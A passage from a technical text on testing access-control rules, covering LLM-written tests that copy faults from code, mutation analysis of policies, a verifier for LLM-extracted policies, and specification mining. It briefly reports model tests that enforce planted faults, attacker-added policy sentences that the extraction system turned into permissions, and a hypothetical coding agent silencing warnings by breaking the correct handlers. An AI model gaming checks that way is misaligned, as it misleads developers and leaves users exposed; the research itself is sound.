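The last group of tests sends a request that could reveal the fault but lists the wrong result as the expected one. Suppose the ownership check is reversed. A developer runs a request from one member for another member's record, sees it succeed, and records success as the expected result. The test then passes, although the request should have been refused. Some test generators work this way by design. EvoSuite, a widely used tool for Java, assumes that the current code is correct and records its behaviour as the expected result. Developers use such tests for regression testing, which checks that later changes do not alter what already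 works.

The table sets these suites against the four mistakes in the small rule.

| Tests | Whole rule reversed | Ownership test reversed | No check | Any signed-in caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard replaced by a stand-in | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Positive tests as administrator | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Positive tests as administrator and member | found | found | missed | missed |
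| Expected answers copied from the code | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Member requests another's record, refusal expected | found | found | found | found |

The negative test in the bottom row catches all four mistakes, but it can't replace the positive tests, because a guard that refused everybody would pass it.

### Do models test the intention or the code?

A model that writes tests could in principle do better than EvoSuite, because it can guess what a program is for from names, comments and instructions. But it usually reads the code as well. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that when the code is the main description of a program's behaviour, a model may base its expected answers on what the code does rather than what it should do.

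In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested which of the two a model follows. They took methods from 24 open-source Java projects and planted faults in copies of them. They then showed a model one version of a method, the steps of a test and an assertion (the line that states the expected result), and asked whether the assertion was correct. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would give the same verdict with or without the planted fault. The table shows how often each model accepted a correct assertion when the prompt contained the whole class and its documentation.

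| Model | Code correct | Code faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was wrong. GPT-5-mini, the newest model and the only one built to reason before answering, was the most accurate on correct code, but its accuracy also fell the most, by 27 points. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs made little difference. Replacing meaningful test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var1` lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. In an access-control test, a model may therefore get information about P from a name like `strangerCannotOpenRecord` that it would not get from a reversed guard.

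The experiment is about judging assertions. The researchers had the models write assertions only for correct code, so that part of the study could not show whether the models would copy a fault.

### Writing the tests after the code

In a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested this by having five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short Python tasks from three standard benchmarks. They kept solutions that gave wrong outputs, at most one per task, and asked the model that wrote each one to write tests for it. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

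Tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests in the conversation where it had just produced the faulty code, they detected about 14%. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the prompt contained the code, including the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average. Asking the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

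The researchers distinguished triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and it detects the fault if the expected answer is also right. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the other tests, yet they detected more. Suite size did not explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to verify its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger suite detected fewer faults. Line coverage did not explain it either, since it was about 95% or higher in every set-up except the one that showed the model only the code. The expected answers are therefore the likely cause, although the researchers did not examine them directly.

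Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, but none of the tasks involved access control. The researchers also discarded any solution that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, which favoured subtle faults and would have excluded a completely reversed function. The results are therefore more relevant to partial inversions, such as the reversed ownership test, which leaves half the cases in the small rule correct.

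### Generated tests in a growing project

Charoosaei and colleagues examined what happens when such tests stay in a project. They took 145 past pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted 60,780 small faults in the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.

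| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. This is partly due to the procedure, because a test that has to pass on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The researchers found revealing tests only because they kept those that still failed when the model ran out of turns, which ordinary tools discard. The ratio therefore reflects a common way of working as much as the model's judgement, and it comes from one small model and artificial faults.

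One of the planted faults reversed a check for a missing optimizer in SciPy, so that a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. This matters for guards because they often refuse access with an error. A test asserting that a teacher who calls a function gets "Access denied" would look like a sensible security test, but it would pass with the education app's reversed guard and fail once the guard was corrected.

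The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced it. In most of the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty lines. Tests written by the projects' developers caught 36% of the faults at some point in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. These figures show that ordinary development seldom corrects a test with a wrong expectation, but they don't measure how long a real bug would last, because the researchers kept putting the faults back.

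### The comparison with older generators

Tools such as EvoSuite are a weak baseline when the fault is already in the code. They record whatever the code does as the expected result, so they can expose a crash but not access that is wrongly granted. Models do find some of these faults. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, an older code model, on 36 real bugs from Java projects. Each prompt contained a test known to expose the bug, with its assertions removed, and the model had to write new ones. When the prompt included the whole faulty class, the new assertions failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one in 54% of cases, compared with about 40% when the prompt gave less context.

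That is much better than the 14% in the follow-up by Konstantinou and colleagues, but the task was easier because the models were given an input certain to trigger the bug and had to supply only the expected answer. For the small rule, this would mean telling the model that a member requests someone else's record and asking what should happen. In practice, whoever writes the test must also think of that request, which is much of the work.

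Models also have a slight advantage in protecting working code against later mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues compared assertions from four models with EvoSuite's on the same test steps, using the mutation score, which is the share of small planted faults that a suite detects. The models scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by about a percentage point or less, with both sides near 19%. This suggests that a generated test could help if somebody later reverses a correct guard. But the comparison used only assertions that passed on the original, correct code, so it doesn't show whether generated tests would detect a guard that was reversed from the start.

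### Tests written from the requirement

If a model never sees the code, it cannot copy a reversed condition from it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tried withholding the code for ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired versions, described the correct behaviour in ordinary language, and wrote a reference oracle by hand. They then gave five models the description and the method's name and signature, and each model wrote Java code to compute the expected answers.

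The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the reference oracle on 88.9% of test cases and the actual program on 85.9%. Four of the five models matched the reference more often than the program, as desired, but the gap was only two or three points. It could hardly have been large, because the reference oracle and the program matched each other on 95.8% of cases. Ma and Eisty, who call the work a pilot, wrote each description from the bug's repair, so it already covered the behaviour that had gone wrong, which a real requirement often leaves out.

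Hiding the code doesn't guarantee correct expected answers, either. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models the statements of 114 programming-contest problems and asked for test inputs with expected outputs. On inputs where three accepted solutions agreed, one model's outputs matched theirs only 28% of the time and the other's 50%. These results probably overstate the difficulty for guards, because contest problems require calculation, while the small rule requires only a yes or no.

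Taking expected outputs from a trusted program has its own risk. Liang and colleagues also took them from one accepted solution, and measured how many more faulty programs a test suite caught after they varied its inputs. The gain appeared to be about 12 points but shrank to about 2 once they removed tests on which other accepted solutions disagreed or failed. Human reviewers agreed that about 94% of such disputed inputs were invalid under the problem statement, so the problem defined no correct output for them. A guard that works well for ordinary callers can mislead in the same way if nobody deliberately chose its answers for suspended accounts or deleted records.

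Testing access control from requirements is difficult mainly because the requirement may not contain the rule. In the earlier example, the request for an invoice page gives a model enough information to write the positive test, but to write the negative test, the model has to guess whose invoices a customer is not allowed to see.

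## Mutation analysis: planting reversed rules to test the tests

To check whether a test suite would detect a reversed guard, a developer can reverse the guard on purpose and run the tests. If they all still pass, they would also miss an accidental reversal. Mutation analysis repeats this experiment with many small, deliberate faults. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described it for ordinary programs in 1978, and by 2007 researchers were applying it to access-control policies.

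### How the score works

A mutant is a copy of a program or policy with one small fault in it. The analysis has five steps:

1. Start with code whose tests all pass.
2. Generate mutants by applying mutation operators, which are recipes for a single change, such as replacing `<` with `>` or "permit" with "deny".
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
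4. Examine the survivors and set aside the equivalent mutants, which give the same answer as the original for every possible input.
5. Compute the mutation score, then write tests for the remaining survivors and repeat until the score is acceptable.

```
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

*Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) gives an example of an equivalent mutant. A function that returns the smaller of two numbers copies `x` into `minval` and then checks whether `y < x`. Changing the check to `y < minval` makes no difference, because `minval` equals `x` at that point, so no test can kill this mutant. In ordinary programs, people often have to find such cases by hand. Equivalent mutants are easier to find when a guard depends on only a few yes-or-no facts, because a tester can list every case and compare the original guard's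 results with the mutant's.

The score is informative only if small planted faults resemble the faults that matter. In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon name the two assumptions that mutation analysis relies on. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers mostly make fairly simple mistakes, and the coupling hypothesis is that tests which catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. The paper cites work by Andrews and others that found some evidence for coupling, but cautions that both assumptions "remain critical".

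### Five mutants of the small rule

In code, the small rule is:

```
return user.isAdmin || record.ownerId === user.id;
```

The table shows five mutants of this line and the results of running three tests on each. The first two tests pass if the code permits the request, and the last passes if the code refuses it.

| Mutant | Administrator, own record | Member, own record | Member, another's record |
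|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the whole rule | killed | killed | killed |
| Change "or" to "and" | survives | killed | survives |
| Drop the ownership test | survives | killed | survives |
| Always permit | survives | survives | killed |
| Negate the ownership test | survives | killed | killed |

A suite with only the administrator's test kills one of the five mutants. Adding the test for the member's own record raises the total to four, and adding the negative test raises it to five.

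Ennahbaoui and El Hajji distinguish changes that relax a policy, by adding a permission or removing a prohibition, from changes that restrict it. Only a negative test can kill a mutant that purely relaxes the policy, such as "always permit", and only a positive test can kill one that purely restricts it. A single score doesn't show which kind of mutant survived. The two positive tests score 80%, even though the one mutant they miss is "always permit".

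A mutation score depends on which mutants the tester generated, even when the tests kill all five. If a sixth mutant removed the administrator check and permitted only owners, all three tests would still pass, and the score would fall from 100% to 83%. To kill that mutant, the suite would need a test in which an administrator opens somebody else's record.

A rule that depends on two yes-or-no facts has four cases, so there are 16 possible guards, 15 of them wrong. A suite that tests all four cases against the right answers catches every wrong guard. For a guard this small, testing every case is simpler than mutation analysis. But the number of cases doubles with each additional fact, so a rule that depends on ten facts has 1,024 cases, and mutants then help a tester choose which to try.

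### Operators for access-control rules

When a policy is made of separate rules, the mutation operators change whole rules instead of symbols in code. *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) uses a library as its example. Students may borrow books on working days but not on holidays, library staff may modify accounts on working days, and only the director may create accounts. The table applies the main operators to this policy, assuming that the library refuses any request that no rule covers.

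| Operator | Example of a mutant | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to prohibition | Students may not borrow on working days | restricts |
| Prohibition to permission | Students may borrow on holidays | relaxes |
| Replace the role | The secretary, not the director, may create accounts | both |
| Replace a role with a narrower one | Only the secretary, not all staff, may modify accounts | restricts |
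| Replace the context | The director may create accounts on holidays, not working days | both |
| Add a rule | Students may create accounts | relaxes |

Ennahbaoui and El Hajji describe the added rule as a way to probe the default. A test can kill the mutant in the bottom row only by sending a request that the original policy does not mention.

They also state that these operators never produce equivalent mutants, because each mutant contains different rules from the original. But different rules can still give the same answers. For example, if the library already refuses any request that no rule covers, adding "students may not create accounts" changes none of the answers. Pretschner and colleagues, who use almost the same operators, remove such mutants before computing the score. They also give a changed rule priority over any existing rule it conflicts with, so that the planted fault takes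 effect.

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines 11 mutation operators for XACML, a standard policy language written in XML. The "change rule effect" operator swaps permit and deny in one rule, which plants an inversion directly. Eight others make the conditions that decide when a rule or policy applies always true or always false. The remaining two change the combining algorithm, which determines the answer when rules conflict. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) uses a later set of 14 operators for a newer version of the language. This set also includes operators that insert or remove a "not" in a condition, reorder the rules or delete one.

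*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) reports that XACML is no longer widely used, partly because its policies are complex and hard to maintain. But the operators also work for other languages, and several of them reproduce faults that models have written.

| Fault described earlier | Operator that would plant it |
|---|---|
| Reversed guard in the education app | Change the rule's effect, or insert or remove a "not" |
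| Invoice page without an ownership check | Make the ownership condition always true |
| Prohibition on nurses with no deny rule | Delete a rule |
| Policy that admits everyone it does not expressly refuse | Change the combining algorithm |
| Second login route with built-in credentials | None |

The last fault bypasses the guard without changing its logic, so no change to the rules can imitate it. The other rows suggest that simple mutants are a reasonable model of some faults in AI-written code, but these individual cases don't show how common each fault is.

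### Experiments on policy test suites

Martin and Xie generated 906 mutants from 11 XACML policies. Five of the policies came from Fedora, a system for managing digital content, and the others were research examples. They compared three ways of choosing access requests. The first generated 50 random requests for each policy. The second kept only enough of those to exercise the same parts of the policy. The third used a tool called Cirg, which compares the policy with altered versions of itself to find requests that get different decisions.

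| Requests | Average number per policy | Average share of rules exercised | Average share of mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from the random ones | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Generated by Cirg | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

Cirg's requests exercised almost every rule but missed about two mutants in five. Rule coverage is therefore a poor substitute for a mutation score, just as line coverage was for ordinary tests. The true scores are probably somewhat higher, because Martin and Xie divided by all the mutants, including any equivalent ones. Their analysis tool flagged fewer than 1% of mutants as equivalent, but it could not handle some kinds of change.

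Reversed rules were among the easiest faults to catch, with a kill rate of at least 90%. This is expected for Cirg, because the altered versions it worked from were essentially the policies with one rule reversed. Changes to the combining algorithm were the hardest to catch, with a kill rate below 11%, although many of those mutants may have been equivalent. The results also depended heavily on whether the requests were relevant to the policy. For a conference-reviewing system's policy, the 50 random requests matched none of the rules and killed none of the 82 mutants, whereas Cirg's 15 requests killed 79.

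Xu and colleagues explain such results with three conditions that a request must meet to kill a mutant:

- Reachability: the request makes the program evaluate the altered part.
- Necessity: the altered part gives a different result from the original part.
- Propagation: the difference changes the final answer.

One mutant of the small rule negates the ownership test. An administrator's request fails the reachability condition because JavaScript skips the right-hand side of `||`, where the ownership test is, when the left is true. Any member's request meets all three conditions because it reaches the negated test, which always gives the opposite result, and nothing else in the rule can override that result.

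The same conditions explain why some testing methods do better than others. Xu and colleagues collected mutation scores for these methods from earlier experiments. Three of the methods are easy to try on the small rule. Rule coverage requires each rule to apply at least once. Decision coverage requires each condition as a whole to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each part of a condition can change the outcome on its own.

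| Method | Scores in earlier experiments | Requests that satisfy it for the small rule | Mutants killed out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 50% to 63.6% | Administrator/own | 1 |
| Decision coverage | 62.5% to 96.6% | Administrator/own, member/other | 3 |
| MC/DC | 97.7% to 100% | Administrator/other, member/own, member/other | 5 |

The MC/DC requests also kill the sixth mutant, which drops the administrator test. The result for decision coverage depends on which requests happen to be chosen. Replacing administrator/own with member/own would raise it from three to five. High scores do not carry over to every policy; Xu and colleagues mention some on which rule coverage scored as low as 26% and the other two methods as low as 50%.

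Pretschner and colleagues asked whether tests need to take the policy into account. Tests built only from lists of roles, actions and contexts killed about as many mutants as the same number of random tests. Some strategies that started from the policy's rules and tried pairs of values did considerably better than random tests, with comparatively few requests.

### Turning survivors into tests

When a mutant survives, the tester looks for a request on which the mutant and the original give different answers, then decides which answer is right. For "always permit", the only such request in the small rule is a member asking for someone else's record, so that request is the missing negative test. On larger policies, a tool such as Cirg can search for these requests and output each one with the policy's current response for a developer to inspect.

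A project may already have tests that call the right functions without checking who may use those functions. *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* proposes automatically adapting these tests to check security, using mutated policies, and applies the method to Java programs.

A mutant can survive a sound test if a second check enforces the same rule. Suppose the server's code and a row-level security policy in the database both enforce ownership. If a tester removes the server's check, the negative test still passes because the database rejects the request. To kill this mutant, the tester would have to test the server's check separately.

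Ennahbaoui and El Hajji propose using this effect to find undocumented guards. The developer changes the policy, writes tests for the new rules, and switches off every known guard. If a request is still refused, a hidden guard must be blocking it. Some hidden restrictions are not conditions in the code. In one of their examples, secretaries cannot modify accounts because the program has no function that would let them. They offer no experiments to support the proposal.

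### Testing a verifier with mutants

Mutation analysis can also test a program that checks policies written by a language model. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns policy documents into Next Generation Access Control policies, the standard in which a prohibition overrides a permission. Language models rewrite ambiguous sentences, sort each sentence by the kind of rule it expresses and extract the rule. When the first model's confidence is low, the system takes a vote among several others. The system outputs a graph of permissions, prohibitions, group memberships and automatic responses to events.

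The researchers tested the system on two sets of requirements for a medical-records system and one each for conference management and course registration. With the original wording, it extracted the right rule from 97.3% to 99.6% of sentences, depending on the set, and made seven errors in 714 sentences overall. When the researchers paraphrased 38 sentences from one document, the results were consistent with anything from no loss of accuracy to a drop of about 20 percentage points.

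One wrong rule can give the wrong people access to a record, so a separate verifier checks the finished graph. It looks for sentences the graph leaves out, rules of the wrong type, permissions that contradict prohibitions, incomplete event rules and duplicates. To test the verifier, Habib and colleagues planted faults in the graphs with eight mutation operators.

| Planted fault | Detected |
|---|---|
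| Remove a permission | 119 of 120 |
| Add a permission that no sentence supports | 120 of 120 |
| Replace one operation with another, such as "view" with "edit" | 120 of 120 |
| Add a permission that contradicts a prohibition | 78 of 78 |
| Swap the two ends of a permission | 118 of 120 |
| Turn a permission into a prohibition | 120 of 120 |
| Duplicate a permission | 120 of 120 |
| Delete the response from an event rule | 120 of 120 |

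The verifier caught 915 of the 918 mutants, or 99.7%. All three misses involved one rule that already contained an extraction error. The verifier had flagged that rule before the experiment, so adding another fault to it did not change any of the measurements.

In the first run, the verifier missed all 60 unsupported permissions planted in two of the four graphs, because it checked that the graph reflected every sentence but not that every permission came from a sentence. Habib and colleagues then required each permission and prohibition to carry the identifier of its source sentence. This raised detection of unsupported permissions in those two graphs from 0% to 100%, and overall detection from 93.1% to 99.7%.

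The repair covers fewer errors than the jump suggests, because the planted permissions had no source identifier and the new check only has to detect that the identifier is missing. A wrong permission does have an identifier if it comes from a real sentence that the model misread or from a sentence that an attacker added to the document. In a test with 24 such added sentences, the system produced the permission the attacker wanted for 16. The verifier compares the graph with the document, so it accepts a permission that accurately reflects an added sentence.

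Habib and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the eight operators around the verifier's own checks. They therefore made four more from mistakes the system had made, this time keeping the source identifiers. The verifier caught between 96.7% and 99.2% of three types of fault but only 9.2% of the fourth, which turns a permission for one item into a permission for the whole group that contains it. For example, permission to edit a patient's identification number becomes permission to edit the entire patient record, including the password and security question. The verifier usually misses this fault because the broader rule has a valid source, the right type and no conflict with other rules.

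Grouping all the faults by their consequences makes this weakness clearer.

| Consequence | Detected |
|---|---|
| Fail-open, visible in the graph's structure | 438 of 438 (100%) |
| Fail-open, plausible broadening of a permission | 69 of 183 (37.7%) |
| Fail-closed | 593 of 597 (99.3%) |
| Duplicate rule only | 120 of 120 (100%) |

The verifier is therefore weakest on faults that let people in and look reasonable. Its near-perfect results on the simple planted faults did not carry over to one realistic type, which is a reason for caution about the coupling hypothesis. A further check flags any permission for a whole group if the source sentence names a more specific item in it. In a trial, this check caught 114 of the 120 mutants that the verifier had mostly missed, but it also sent 2.3% to 5.3% of correct permissions to a person for review.

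The perfect result for structural fail-open faults also needs a qualification. One of the eight operators turns a permission into a prohibition, but none of the twelve makes the more dangerous change of turning a prohibition into a permission. The closest one adds a contradictory permission but leaves the prohibition in place. Because prohibitions take priority in this standard, the program would still refuse the request. Habib and colleagues count the 78 resulting mutants as fail-open, although these make the rules contradictory without giving anyone access.

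The verifier might well catch a prohibition that had become a permission, since it also runs tests that a model wrote from the original sentences. The experiment does not show whether it would. There would have been few cases to test, because the four graphs contain only 23 prohibitions among 1,933 connections, and the conference system's graph has none.

### A perfect score for a reversed guard

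Mutation analysis starts from code whose tests pass, so it measures whether the tests would notice a change from the present code. It does not measure whether the present code is right. As before, I(q) is the code's answer to request q and P(q) the intended one. Let M(q) be a mutant's answer. If every test passes on the present code, every expected answer equals I(q), and the suite kills the mutant exactly when:

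- the suite contains a request q such that M(q) ≠ I(q).

This condition does not include the intended policy P, so the suite can still get a perfect score if the guard is already reversed and the developer copied the expected answers from it.

The small rule shows how. Suppose the code in use already has a reversed ownership test:

```
return user.isAdmin || record.ownerId !== user.id;
```

A test generator sends the same three requests as before and records what happens. The administrator gets in, the member cannot open their own record, and the member can open somebody else's. The tester then applies the same five operators to this line, and the recorded tests kill all five mutants, scoring 100%. One of those mutants negates the ownership check, which restores the correct rule. The suite kills it because a member can now open their own record and the recorded result was a refusal, so the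 analysis counts the correct guard as a detected fault.

Studies differ in how they decide whether a test has killed a mutant. Xu and colleagues take each expected answer from the access-control requirement and assume that the original policy is correct. If it isn't, a suitable test fails before anyone generates a mutant. Martin and Xie instead count a mutant as killed when its answer differs from the original policy's answer. Their method is easy to automate because it needs no written requirement, but it uses the original policy as the oracle, so it can't show that the original is wrong.

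In a sample policy that Martin and Xie simplified from Fedora, one rule refuses three named accounts, including `fedoraAdmin`, when they ask to disseminate a particular object. Another rule permits everyone else. Two requests, one from `fedoraAdmin` and one from a stranger, are enough to kill both mutants that reverse a rule. But nobody could tell from the policy or the mutation score whether the policy's author meant to refuse the administrator and admit strangers.

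Text2NGAC's final test has the same limit. Habib and colleagues loaded one of the extracted policies into the standard's reference software and sent it 55 requests. All 55 answers matched the expected ones, but the researchers had worked out the expected answers from that same policy. They describe the result as evidence that the software enforces the policy faithfully, not that the policy matches the source document. Pretschner and colleagues similarly warn that if a guard and its tests are both generated from one policy, the tests will mostly find errors in the generator.

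A high score is still useful to someone who knows the intended policy. If the current guard is one mutation away from the correct one, the correct guard is among the mutants. A suite that kills it must contain a request that the current guard gets wrong, with the wrong answer as the expected result. In the example, that test would expect a member to be denied access to their own record. A person reading the tests has a good chance of noticing this, and may not have much to read, since Cirg used fewer than six requests per policy on average.

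This reasoning fails when the guard lacks a check. The invoice page described earlier requires customers to sign in but does not check whose invoice they request. Its guard has only a few possible mutants, which remove the login check, reverse it, or refuse everyone. Two tests kill them all, one in which a customer opens their own invoice and one in which a visitor without an account is refused. The mutation score is 100% even though no test tries to open another customer's invoice. Operators that alter or delete conditions cannot produce the missing ownership check because they only change existing code. An operator could insert the check, but its designer would have to know that ownership should matter.

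## Specification mining: recovering the policy that was intended

If nearly every other page in the application compares a record's owner with the caller, the invoice page, which lacks this check, probably should too. Specification mining is the automatic search for such rules. A miner takes a program's code, a record of its runs, its current permissions or its documents, and produces candidate rules that a person can read or another tool can check. The aim is to estimate the intended policy P, usually from evidence about the implemented policy I.

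### Rules from recorded runs

Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications* (2002), introduced the approach for rules about the order in which programs call a library's functions. A network server, for example, has to create a socket (an endpoint for connections), give it an address, listen, accept each connection and eventually close the socket. The method has four steps:

1. Run programs with extra code that logs each call, its arguments and its result.
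2. Link each call that produces a value to the later calls that use it.
3. Cut the log into short scenarios about a few related objects, and replace particular values with standard names so that similar scenarios look alike.
4. Learn a state machine, a diagram of allowed sequences, that generates the scenarios, and delete the steps that few scenarios use.

A person then inspects the state machine, and a checking tool can search other programs for departures from it. The last step assumes that common behaviour is usually correct. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, calls this taking a "vote". It also says the miner works from runs instead of source code because runs contain fewer bugs.

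The main experiment concerned a rule from the manual of X11, a windowing system. A program that takes control of the user's current selection, for copying and pasting, must pass on the time of the event that prompted it to do so. The miner could not find this rule when Ammons and colleagues trained it on all their programs, because several programs broke the rule. They then added the runs one at a time, and an expert inspected each run that did not fit the rule learned so far. Five of the 16 programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and three used the selection mechanism for a different, harmless purpose. Without those five, the miner's final state machine closely matched the manual.

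A minority of bad examples was enough to make the vote fail, and the researchers could tell because a manual stated the rule. Logs from the Lovable education app would have been far worse training data, because in the functions with the reversed guard, every anonymous request succeeded and every signed-in request failed. A specification miner would have learned that pattern as the rule.

### Rules from what most of the code does

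In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues inferred rules from source code without running it, by treating each line as evidence of what its programmer believed. Some beliefs can be inferred with certainty. For example, a programmer who uses the data a pointer refers to must believe that the pointer is not null. If the line before established that the pointer is null, the two beliefs contradict each other. One such contradiction is enough to show an error, regardless of what most of the code does.

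This idea could expose a reversed guard if later code depends on the right caller having passed it. Here is an invented database function with the education app's check:

```
IF auth.role() = 'authenticated' THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Access denied';
END IF;
INSERT INTO audit_log (user_id, event)
  VALUES (auth.uid(), 'exam deleted');
```

The guard stops every signed-in caller, but the last line records the caller's user ID, which only a signed-in caller has. A tool that modeled what these two functions return could report the contradiction in every copy of the code, however many there were. It would find no contradiction in a function that never uses the caller's identity.

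Other beliefs are only possible ones. If a programmer calls one function before another, the order may be a rule or a coincidence. Engler and colleagues therefore wrote templates with blanks, including "Does security check Y protect X?" The tool tries each candidate for the blanks and counts n, the places where X occurs, and e, the places where Y comes first. It then ranks the exceptions with a standard statistic:

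```
z(n, e) = (e/n - p0) / sqrt(p0 * (1 - p0) / n)
```

Here p0 is a baseline share, typically 0.9, and z is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds it. Suppose an application has 100 handlers (the functions that answer requests), and 97 of them check ownership before returning a record. The numerator is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07, and the denominator is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. So z is about 2.3, and the tool reports the other three handlers as likely errors.

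| Handlers | Handlers that check ownership | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 97 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | −13.3 |
| 100 | 3 | −29 |

A 97% share ranks higher when it comes from more handlers. The reader starts at the top of the list and stops when too many reports are wrong, rather than applying a fixed threshold. Engler and colleagues first tried a fixed threshold, but a low one produced too many false alarms and a high one hid the interesting errors.

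The bottom row describes an application in which a model left the ownership check out of 97 handlers and included it in three. The rule "check ownership" has almost no support, so the tool treats the three correct handlers as a coincidence. Engler and colleagues openly state the assumption that "programmers are usually right," on which this method relies.

### Ninety-seven copies of one mistake

That assumption is less safe when one model has written every handler, since coding agents tend to repeat the patterns they find in a repository. Suppose the model reversed the ownership check in 97 handlers and got it right in three:

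```
if (record.ownerId === user.id) return refuse();   // 97 handlers
if (record.ownerId !== user.id) return refuse();   // 3 handlers
```

The result depends on the template. If it checks only whether a handler compares the owner with the caller, all 100 handlers match and the tool reports no exceptions. If it checks whether the handler refuses the owner, 97 of the 100 match. As before, z is about 2.3, and the tool flags the other three handlers, which are the correct ones.

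Engler and colleagues recommend also ranking the negation of a useful template. In this case the negation is the correct rule, that a handler should admit the owner. It scores −29 because the statistic measures how common a rule is, and this one is rare here.

The report could still help a reader who knows the application. Comparing a flagged handler with an unflagged one would show them two opposite rules, and they would probably recognise the right one. But a coding agent told to clear the warnings might reverse the three correct handlers to match the rest, which would make all 100 wrong and leave no warnings.

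An application with 97 such handlers would refuse so many owners that users would soon complain. A repeated fault that only grants extra access, such as checking for a login but not for ownership, is more likely to stay in the code, and the statistic handles it just as badly.

### Security checks in operating systems and websites

*AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) mined access-control rules from the Linux kernel and from Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The tool takes the source code and a list of the functions that perform security checks. For each check, it collects the data that the program reads or changes afterwards, then keeps the accesses that different uses of the check have in common. The function that authorizes reading and writing files had 22 such accesses. If code elsewhere performs most of the same accesses without calling the check, the tool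 reports a violation. Linux 2.6.11 had a fault of this kind, because `readv`, another function for reading files, did not call the check that `read` and `write` called.

The tool inferred 84 rules and found eight real violations, seven of which the systems' developers confirmed. Attackers could have exploited five of them. Six of the eight violations came from the tool's eight high-priority reports. The other two came from its 293 lower-priority warnings, of which Tan and colleagues inspected 28.

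The tool treats any access that comes after a check as protected, so that it does not have to learn what each check's return value means. It would therefore accept a reversed guard, which calls the right function but goes ahead only when the answer is "no". It would also accept a check on the wrong object, as in the Supabase flaw, where the code looked up one organisation's consent and then read another's project. Because the tool does not follow the order of steps along each branch, it can miss that a check is present on one branch but absent from the other. The online shop's deletion code has this structure, because it checked ownership only for signed-in callers.

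MACE, a tool for web applications with no written policy, also looks for inconsistency. For each access to data, it determines what the program has already checked about the caller, then compares the results across requests. If one page deletes a message only after matching its author with the caller, and another deletes messages for anyone signed in, the second page is suspect. MACE found serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in five of seven applications. Because it relies on discrepancies, it can't detect a mistake by comparing two pages that both make it.

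### A catalogue of normal policies

A miner can avoid relying on the application's majority by comparing each guard with policies that are common in other applications. Near and Jackson, in *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications* (2016), did this for sites built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework. They wrote down seven patterns:

- owners may read and change their own records;
- anyone may read public records;
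- callers must sign in for everything else;
- a stored permission allows a particular user a particular operation;
- users may change their own profiles and nobody else's;
- administrators may do everything;
- the application may define further roles.

The tool Space runs the application's code with symbols in place of real values to list the ways a request can read or change data, each with the condition under which the code allows it. The user tells Space which types of record are users, which have owners and so on. A solver then searches for a case that the code allows but none of the access-control patterns allows.

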